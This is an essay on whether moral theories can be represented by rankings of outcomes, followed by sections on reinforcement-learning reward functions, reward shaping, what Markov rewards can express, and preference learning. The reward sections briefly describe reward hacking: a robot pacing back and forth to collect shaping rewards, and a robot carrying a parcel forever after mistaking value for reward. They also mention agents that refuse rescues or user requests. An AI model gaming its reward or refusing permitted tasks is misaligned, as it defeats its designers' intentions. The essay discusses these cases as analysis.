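Sen discussed relative rankings with interest but did not recommend one. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, asked more generally whether moral theories can be represented by expected value. In 1993 the philosopher James Dreier gave a simple recipe, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*. We take the features of an action that are relevant according to a theory, "build them into the consequences", and choose how much weight to give them, as we did with Mara's promise in Savage's theory. Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality of a stigma, because its defenders seemed to say that people should sometimes do less good than they could.

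Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible non-consequentialist theory can be consequentialised. His *Glossary* calls two theories "deontically equivalent" if they give every actual or possible act the same status. Dreier came to think that a theory and its consequentialised version differ only in notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Portmore thinks the consequentialist version can be the better theory, because it keeps what is attractive about utilitarianism without requiring Mara to kill.

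### Choosing the weights

With a weight of −10, Mara may not kill one person to prevent five killings, but she may if the number is high enough. If the gangster would kill ten, both options score −10 and she may do either. If he would kill eleven, she ought to kill. Portmore's *Glossary* includes a theory that multiplies the harm done by a person's own infringements by 500, which would raise the number at which she ought to kill from eleven to 501. Either number looks arbitrary, but the original rule has the same problem unless it is absolute, because it must also give way at some number.

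Another difficulty arises when all the killings are Mara's own. Suppose she planted a bomb yesterday, now regrets it, and can stop it killing two people tonight only by killing a bystander. If each killing she commits counts −10, killing the bystander scores −10 and refusing scores −20. Anyone who thinks she still may not kill the bystander needs a ranking that is relative to time as well as to the person. Her ranking tonight might count a killing she commits tonight as −10 and each killing that results from her actions at other times as −1. Refusing then scores −2 and ranks above killing the bystander.

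Portmore argues that a person's own killings should get extra weight because she has a special responsibility for what she does. This explains why Mara should treat her own killing differently from the gangster's. It is much less clear why she should be more responsible for what she does this afternoon than for the bomb she planted yesterday.

An absolute ban on killing forbids Mara to kill, however many killings she could prevent. If each killing by others subtracts the same amount, a finite penalty on her own killings can't capture this ban, because enough killings by others would outweigh it. S. Andrew Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) gives the usual solution for a ban on lying, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. But if Mara treats killing this way and must kill either one person or two, both options score −∞, so she has no reason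 to prefer killing one. Dreier's "lexically prior" weight avoids this problem. We first compare the number of killings Mara commits and consider everything else only to break ties, just as alphabetical order uses the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

### Absolute bans under risk

So far Mara has known what would happen. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* gives the standard rule for when she doesn't know, which is to maximise expected moral value. We calculate this like Jeffrey's desirability, but from the moral goodness of outcomes instead of someone's preferences.

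Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006) why absolute bans fit this rule badly. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and Mara can save them only by shooting him. She may shoot if he means to kill them, but if he doesn't know what he is doing, he is innocent, and an absolute ban on killing the innocent forbids it. If killing an innocent person has a value of −∞, any chance that he is innocent gives shooting an expected value of −∞, so she could never shoot, however good her evidence. A lexical ranking has much the same effect, because she must minimise the chance of killing an innocent person before considering the ten.

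An absolutist could instead permit shooting when the chance of innocence is below some threshold, say 5%. Suppose two such skiers are on separate slopes, each threatening ten people, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Mara may shoot either one considered alone, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so she may not shoot both. The absolutist could apply the threshold only to single shots, but with a hundred skiers Mara could then shoot them all, with a 98% chance of killing at least one innocent person.

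Finite weights cause no such conflict. If killing an innocent skier counts as −10 and each avalanche death as −1, shooting one skier has an expected value of −0.4, compared with −10 for not shooting. With two skiers, the expected values are −0.8 for shooting both and −20 for shooting neither. However, finite weights mean that the ban on killing innocent people is no longer absolute.

Seth Lazar consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory to allow this kind of calculation. He ranks outcomes by the theory's verdicts for cases where the facts are known, then applies decision theory to cases where they are not. But the ranking does not always determine what decision theory will recommend. Suppose that Mara's killing someone scores −1, and that *n* killings by others score −*n*/(*n* + 1). Five killings by others score about −0.83, and no number of them reaches −1. When outcomes are certain,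 this ranking therefore forbids Mara to kill just as strictly as the lexical one. But if an act would certainly prevent five killings and has a 50% chance of killing an innocent person, its expected score is −0.5, compared with −0.83 for not acting. She ought to take the risk on this ranking but not on the lexical one. Lazar's theory must therefore imply how much worse one act is than another, not only which is worse, and a theory with an absolute ban on killing may not imply that.

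### Theories that do not fit one ranking

Brown argues that many theories cannot be consequentialised at all, if consequentialism means that everyone ought to maximise one thing, the good. He treats a choice as a choice among possible worlds, complete ways that things could be. A theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds always puts the right options first. He proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

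- **Agent neutrality**: if two people face the same set of worlds, the same ones are right for both.
- **No moral dilemmas**: in every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance**: if x is right and y wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The rule against killing fails the first condition. In one world Mara violates somebody's right and Nils violates none, and in another their roles are reversed. Under the rule, Mara ought to choose the second world and Nils the first, but a shared ranking cannot put each world above the other.

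Some absolutist theories violate the second condition, since they imply that a person can be in a position where everything she could do is wrong. Brown requires rankings to be transitive, so a ranking of finitely many options always has at least one that nothing outranks, and that option is permitted. Martin Peterson proposed a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C, and C above A, so that each option has another above it. Brown's requirement excludes such rankings, and Dreier answers that theories on which every option can be wrong are implausible anyway.

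Brown's example for the third condition is a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. With options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, so 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking gives both results, because it would have to place 80 below 100 in the first choice and level with it in the second.

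Heroic acts cause a similar problem. Hedden points out that a framework of maximising expected value cannot represent theories that distinguish acts beyond the call of duty from merely permissible ones. If Winkelried's sacrifice scores higher than staying in line, staying in line is forbidden. If the two score the same, his heroism disappears. Some consequentialists use two rankings instead, and forbid an act only if some alternative beats it on both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of someone who can take two painkillers herself or give one each to two strangers, whose pain is as bad as hers. Let each person's relief be worth 5:

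| | She takes both | She gives them away |
|---|---|---|
| Relief for others | 0 | 10 |
| All relief, with her own counted ten times | 50 | 10 |

Each option comes first on one ranking, so both are permissible. This fits common sense, but it takes two functions to do it.

To accommodate the killing rule, a consequentialiser can rank pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds alone. Brown compares this to a race in which all the runners aim to win, although each aims at a different result. He objects that many such rankings fit the rule equally well. The rule determines how Mara ranks her own options but not whether her refusing ranks above Nils's refusing in a different choice, so nothing counts as *the* good. This seems less damaging than he suggests, because nobody needs to compare Mara's refusing with Nils's to decide what either should do. But the objection does rule out reading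 the numbers as amounts of a single quantity that everybody should increase.

Brown also admits that his first condition depends on assuming that different people could face the same set of worlds. A complete world includes who is choosing. If Nils can never choose any of the worlds open to Mara, a shared ranking could favour each of them refusing in their own worlds. But a ranking tailored to every chooser might only record what each of them ought to do.

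### Scoring the answers after the exam

The simplest way to consequentialise a moral theory is to score every act it permits 1 and every act it forbids 0. Whenever the theory permits at least one act, the highest-scoring acts are exactly the ones it permits. The method fails for moral dilemmas, where the theory forbids every act, so they all score 0 and none outranks another. Otherwise it works for any theory, but we can assign the scores only after finding out what the theory permits.

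The same method works in other directions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can "Kantianise" utilitarianism by saying that an act shows proper respect for humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure. A Kantian principle then yields utilitarian verdicts. Nobody would conclude that Bentham was a Kantian, so matching verdicts alone are no reason to call Kant a consequentialist.

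Brown argues that consequentialism need not be empty if it defines the good as whatever people ought to maximise. He compares it with the eighteenth-century theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. "The substance released in burning is released in burning" sounds trivially true, but it is false if there is no such substance. Similarly, consequentialism could be false, because there may be no one thing that everybody ought to maximise. This answer avoids triviality by excluding the relative rankings that consequentialisers use to reproduce the rule against killing.

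### Whether relative goodness is a kind of goodness

Sen compared moral evaluation with looking at a mountain. Everest can be beautiful from five miles to the south but not from five miles to the east, and both judgements can be objective. Regan thinks the comparison fails. The two observers of Everest can both be right because different patterns of light reach them. When Jones's son Tommy breaks his leg, Jones may call it terrible and Smith may think it not quite so bad, but there are no different patterns of "moral light" to explain how both could be right. How the injury "looks" from Jones's moral position is just his moral judgement of it.

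In ordinary use, "good from his point of view" means that something serves his interests. If a hated uncle dies just before finding a cure for Alzheimer's disease and leaves Jones a fortune, the death is good from Jones's point of view. But when a killing by Mara counts −10 in her ranking, the reason is not that it would be bad *for* her, since an angry gangster might be worse for her. In 2007 Mark Schroeder made a related objection. People find it attractive that one may always do what is best, but "better relative to Mara" is a theorist's term, and nobody had a view about it before philosophers introduced it. The appeal of doing what is best therefore doesn't carry over to doing what is best relative to oneself.

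Defenders reply by explaining relative betterness in terms of preference, much as fitting-attitude theorists explain value. One outcome ranks above another for Mara if she ought to prefer it. Dreier finds it plausible that he should prefer his children's safety to yours and that you should prefer the reverse. This gives the relative ranking a clear meaning. But Regan had already remarked that saying Jones ought to *care* more about Tommy's leg seems different from saying the injury is worse from Jones's point of view. Mara can accept that five killings are worse than one and still think she ought to prefer not to kill.

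On this reading, the ranking need not just copy the theory's verdicts, because we can judge what a person ought to prefer separately from what anyone ought to do. Portmore asks us to imagine that Sergio can rescue only one of two groups of drowning people, and that your child is in the slightly smaller group. Perhaps Sergio ought to save the larger group, but you ought to hope that he saves your child. The two kinds of judgement can also conflict. If a theory requires a mother to turn her daughter in to the police, and we think she ought to prefer not to, a consequentialist must revise one judgement or the other. Portmore accepts this, and would give up some of the original theory's verdicts if necessary. In *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, Paul Hurley claims that the method fails even for standard Aristotelian and Kantian ethics, because it either leaves out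 features that matter to their verdicts or includes them and is no longer a substantive form of consequentialism.

Benjamin Sachs pointed out that non-consequentialists can also use the ranking. A Kantian can agree that Mara ought to refuse and ought to prefer refusing, but will add that Mara ought to prefer it *because* killing the stranger would be wrong. The remaining disagreement is about whether the wrongness of killing explains why Mara ought to prefer refusing, or the reverse.

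### Matching verdicts and explaining them

Theories can agree on every verdict and still commit people to different things. This challenges Dreier's claim that the two versions differ only in notation, which would leave nothing to disagree about. Suppose one person thinks that acts are right because God wills them and that God, being good, wills people to maximise pleasure, while another thinks that acts are right simply because they maximise pleasure. They approve of all the same acts. But if both became convinced that God wills torture, only the first would have to conclude that torture is right, so their theories differ in more than notation, unlike two thermometer scales.

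Ross had argued that people think a broken promise is bad only because they think breaking it is wrong, and critics make the same complaint about Mara's −10. Portmore reverses the explanation. He thinks that to act is to try to make the world go a certain way, even if the only aim is the act itself, as when someone runs just to run. So it seems natural that reasons for acting come from reasons for preferring that the world go that way. This is less natural when someone else has a claim on the agent. Mara can aim to repay a loan without her reason coming from a preference about how the world goes, since the lender's claim already seems to be enough.

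In 2021 Christopher Howard objected that consequentialisers give the wrong reason for sparing the sixth stranger. He thinks Mara should refuse because the stranger is a person whom she may not use as a mere means, whereas on their account she refuses because she ought to prefer not to kill anyone herself. Portmore replies that the explanation can start with the stranger's value. On this view, Mara ought to respect him because he is a person, so she ought to prefer not to use him, and killing him is wrong because she ought to have that preference.

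That chain is coherent, but the stranger's value alone does not support the middle step. A bystander and the five strangers' families also owe him respect, yet on Sen's kind of ranking they may all prefer that Mara kill him. Portmore can say that Mara ought to prefer refusing because she would be the one using him. The Kantian also needs that fact to explain why the stranger's claim forbids Mara to kill him but does not require her to prevent the other five killings at any cost. But the Kantian can infer directly from Mara's using him that the act is wrong, without first asking what Mara ought to prefer.

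## Reward functions: assigning numbers to the actions of machine agents

Philosophers who consequentialise a moral theory start from its verdicts and look for numbers that reproduce them. Engineers who use reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error, usually choose the numbers first, and the machine then searches for the behaviour that produces the highest total. "Putting value to" actions is a routine part of their work, and they have proved several results about what such numbers can express.

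### Reward and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has five main parts:

- a set of states, the situations the machine can be in
- a set of actions
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action a in state s
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

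"Markov" means that only the present state matters, however the machine reached it. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the machine can expect from then on. The value of an action is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Suppose a delivery robot can hand over a letter, which earns a reward of 5 and ends the task, or collect a parcel, which earns nothing. It can then deliver the parcel, which earns 10 and ends the task, so the state of carrying the parcel has a value of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, collecting the parcel has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than the 5 for handing over the letter. If the discount factor were below 0.5, handing over the letter would have the higher value.

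Collecting the parcel therefore gets two numbers, 0 from R and 9 from Q. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, hold that a goal should specify what to achieve and not how, and R does this here by rewarding only deliveries. They call rewards primary and values secondary because values are predictions of reward, although the machine chooses its actions by their values. In the terms used earlier, R corresponds to final value, and whatever Q adds to R is instrumental value.

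*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) criticises moral philosophers for rarely considering sequences of decisions. The literature on Professor Procrastinate is an exception, and Q can express both sides of that debate. Actualists value accepting the invitation under the policy he will actually follow, and possibilists value it under the best policy open to him. Reinforcement learning uses both functions, so the mathematics doesn't settle which side is right.

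### Different rewards, same behaviour

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell asked in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) which changes to a reward function leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does, as with Savage's utilities. They proved that one can also pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

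to the reward for each step. Suppose Φ is 10 when the robot is carrying the parcel and 0 otherwise:

| Action | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the letter | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Collect the parcel | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Deliver the parcel | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

Collecting and then delivering is still worth 9, and the letter is still worth 5. The method works because when the robot leaves a state, it loses the extra reward it gained by entering it. Over a whole task the additions cancel, except for −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy.

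Engineers use reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards, to encourage a machine before it reaches its goal. Some extra rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. For example, a robot that earns 1 point for every step towards a door, and loses nothing for stepping away, can earn points forever by walking back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, unless one knows more about the environment, an extra reward may make a worse policy look best if it does not equal the change in a score assigned to each state, with the later score discounted.

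The two reward functions in the table differ in what they treat as good for its own sake. In the original, delivering the parcel is the end and collecting it is only a means, while in the other, collecting is rewarded for itself and delivering adds nothing. Someone who watched the robot behave perfectly could not tell which function it was following. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* describe this as an immediate problem for anyone who tries to learn a reward function from behaviour. It is also a problem for a philosopher who tries to infer a person's final values from their choices.

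More observations help reduce the ambiguity. Suppose we let the robot abandon the parcel for a reward of 3. It would do best to deliver the parcel under the original rewards, which give 10 for delivery, but to abandon it under the new ones, which give 0. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022), which identifies all the changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies, notes that earlier researchers did this by combining evidence from several tasks.

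Mistaking value for reward can do serious harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an algorithm that treats a person's ratings of states as evidence about reward, when the person was rating their long-run value. Someone might rightly rate carrying the parcel at 10 and having finished at 0. If the algorithm concludes that every moment of carrying earns 10, then carrying the parcel forever earns 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, so the robot never delivers it. Mill's lover of money, who would rather have it than spend it, makes a similar mistake. The paper proves that the confusion is disastrous in its own example, and warns that even slight confusion can be disastrous.

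### A rule about taking turns

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learner. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of possible courses of events. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

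Their simplest case has two states and two actions, and the task is to do different things in the two states. Taking turns is an everyday example. Suppose a machine gives the front seat of a car to Ann or Ben on Monday, and again on Tuesday. It may choose Ann and then Ben, or Ben and then Ann, but it may not choose the same child twice. The states are the two days. No reward function makes exactly the two fair policies optimal:

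1. Suppose both fair policies are optimal.
2. One of them chooses Ann on Monday and the other chooses Ben. Tuesday comes next whoever sits in front, so both choices must be optimal on Monday.
3. For the same reason, both choices must be optimal on Tuesday.
4. Any policy that makes an optimal choice on each day is optimal, so choosing Ann twice and choosing Ben twice are optimal too.

Even if the fair policies can earn different amounts, they cannot both earn more than both unfair ones. Suppose that choosing Ann earns a on Monday and c on Tuesday, and choosing Ben earns b on Monday and d on Tuesday, with Tuesday's rewards already discounted. The fair policies earn a + d and b + c, and the unfair ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, but if both fair policies earned more than both unfair ones, the fair pair would have the higher total.

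Moore's concept of organic unities explains the failure. The value of taking turns belongs to the two days together, and Moore would record it as the extra amount E. A Markov reward function assigns each day's choice its own number, and the total is just the sum of those numbers, so it can't include E.

In another of their cases, two policies differ only in what the machine would do in a state it never reaches. They earn the same total under every reward function, so Alice cannot make one score higher than the other. This matters for evaluating character, because two people may behave identically all their lives even though one would have betrayed her friends under a temptation that never arose. Aristotle would care about that difference, but both people would earn the same total reward.

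Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. Random sets probably don't resemble tasks anyone would want done, so these results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

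### Which preferences a reward can represent

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked what preferences must be like for a Markov reward function to represent them. They considered preferences among histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and among gambles on histories. Such a function exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

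- **Completeness**: of any two options, one is preferred or the two are equally good.
- **Transitivity**: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence**: mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is preferred.
- **Continuity**: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference**: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a discount that depends only on t.

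The last axiom is their own, and the others are standard in decision theory. Together they imply that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u(h) is the utility of a history h and r(t) is the reward for t. For collecting the parcel and then delivering it, this again gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. These preferences fix the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number. They contain much more information than the best policy in one environment, which is why they remove the ambiguity that Ng, Harada and Russell found.

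Taking turns violates the last axiom. If Ann sat in front on Monday, it is better that Ben does on Tuesday, and if Ben did, it is better that Ann does. Changing who sat in front on Monday therefore reverses the ranking of the two options for Tuesday. Under the axiom, what happened on Monday can only multiply the difference in value between those options by a number between 0 and 1, which can't reverse their ranking.

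Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms still have a utility function on whole histories. We could define the reward for each step as the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But this makes the hypothesis true almost by definition, and the machine would need to store its entire history.

Rules that set a limit on risk violate independence. Suppose the robot must deliver as many parcels as it can, with no more than 0.1 expected collisions a day. On the slow route, it delivers 5 parcels a day with no collisions. On the fast route, it delivers 10 with 0.2 expected collisions, which is over the limit, so the slow route is better. Now suppose the robot has to stay in its depot on half of all days, chosen at random. It then averages 2.5 parcels a day on the slow route and 5 on the fast route. Expected collisions on the fast route fall to 0.1 a day, which is within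 the limit, so the fast route becomes the better choice.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that the best policy under such a limit may be to choose at random. If the robot can go out every day, tossing a coin to choose the route delivers 7.5 parcels with 0.1 expected collisions. No single reward could make tossing the coin better than both routes, because its expected reward would lie between those of the two routes.

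This seems to be as much an objection to the rule as to rewards. If the fast route is too dangerous to take, it is hard to see why the robot may take it whenever a coin lands heads. The absolutist who allowed Mara to shoot a skier if the risk that he was innocent was low enough had a similar problem, since the verdict depended on which choices one grouped together.

### Adding a memory

A designer can often make a Markov reward work by adding information to the state. If Tuesday's state records who sat in front on Monday, a reward of 1 for choosing the other child is enough to make the machine take turns. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The robot earns 1 on reaching the office only if it has already visited the coffee machine, so its position alone doesn't determine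 the reward.

A "reward machine" solves this by keeping a short record, here of whether the robot has fetched the coffee. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this record is just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that ordinary learning algorithms work. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines rewards more generally, so that the reward at each step can depend on every observation and action up to that point.

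*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the desire to keep a promise as an example of something a reward function cannot easily express unless its designer chooses the states carefully. A robot that drove Mara's friend to hospital would need a record that it owed him the lift. It would have to delete the record if he rang to cancel, but not if he merely failed to ring. Someone has to work out these conditions before the machine can learn anything, which means deciding when a promise binds, the question that divided Ross from his critics. Like Savage's consequences, the states can include whatever matters, but the theory doesn't specify what matters.

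### Several scales, and rules about acts

Some researchers replace the single reward with a list of rewards, one for each kind of value. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this for virtues such as honesty and fairness, so that trade-offs between them stay visible. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) argues that it has a philosophical advantage, because one number is hard to interpret as a reason or as a kind of goodness, while several numbers can stand for different moral reasons or different respects in which an action is good.

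The machine still has to choose, and one way is to put some aims before others. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to produce scientific ideas, scores each idea on nine yes-or-no items, five of which it calls primary. If an idea meets at least four of the primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, to encourage progress early in training, its reward is the number of all items it meets. But this formula reverses the intended priority, because an idea that meets three primary items and all four others earns 7, while one that meets all five primary items earns only 5.

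Counting each primary item as 5 and every other item as 1 would fix this, since four primary items would earn 20, while three primary items and all the others would earn 19. The fix is only partial under uncertainty. Absolute priority violates continuity, so finite weights can't represent it, just as they can't represent an absolute ban on killing.

Other designs keep moral rules out of the reward. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward encodes the machine's mission, and logical formulas forbid certain kinds of behaviour in pursuing it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) identifies an obligation with a set of sequences of actions, and uses a partial order of reasons to settle conflicts between obligations. The reward function helps the machine learn to meet its obligations,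 but its numbers aren't used to weigh one obligation against another. This is closer to Ross than to Moore, though Ross offered no fixed order of duties.

The label given to a machine agent is a poor guide to which approach its design follows. In *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), a "deontic" agent on simulated rescue missions checks before each step whether another available action would lead to a preferable *state*, such as one outside a hazard zone, and takes that action if so. It can therefore refuse to rescue someone from a dangerous area. A philosopher would say that this agent follows a ranking of outcomes, one step at a time. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) even classes a system as deontological if its designers wrote down social norms and then had it maximise a utility function, a procedure philosophers call consequentialising.

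### The debate over preferences

Where designers don't know which numbers to choose, they often try to learn them from people. A common method assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer. The probability that someone chooses an option c is then proportional to

exp(β × E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and two options have utilities of 2 and 1, the person should choose the better one about 73% of the time. An algorithm can work backwards from many choices to the utilities.

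Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four claims of the outlook behind such methods, which they call "preferentist". The claims are that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

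One of their objections is that some options cannot be ranked, such as poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom. Neither Savage's theory nor the choice formula can represent this. If Mara chooses her promise over a gift of £100 half the time, and over a gift of £101 half the time, the formula gives both gifts the same utility, even if she always prefers the larger one.

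They also object that a preference contains too little information to represent a value. It records that someone ranks one option above another, but not whether she finds it more honest, more beautiful or more helpful, so it is a poor guide to what she would want in a new situation. They propose a three-stage model of human decisions in which a person evaluates the options by each of her concepts separately, combines the results where she can, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

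Part of the case for preferences survives this. Bowling and colleagues reply to a related worry, that people behave irrationally, by separating people's goals from how they pursue them. A reward could represent a coherent goal even if nobody pursued it coherently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves admit that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that richer representations have drawbacks. For example, if we allow any utility function on whole sequences of actions, we can't tell from someone's purchase of ten apples and then two oranges whether she likes apples better or values exactly that sequence and nothing else.

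They propose that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their social roles, such as the role of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those norms. This would change who decides what counts as good behaviour, and it would let an assistant refuse a request even when its user strongly prefers that it comply. It would still be necessary to choose between norms when they conflict. A person who cannot rank two options may take her time, but a delivery robot at a junction will block the road unless it turns one way or the other, so its designers need a rule for such cases, even if the rule is to stop and ask someone.
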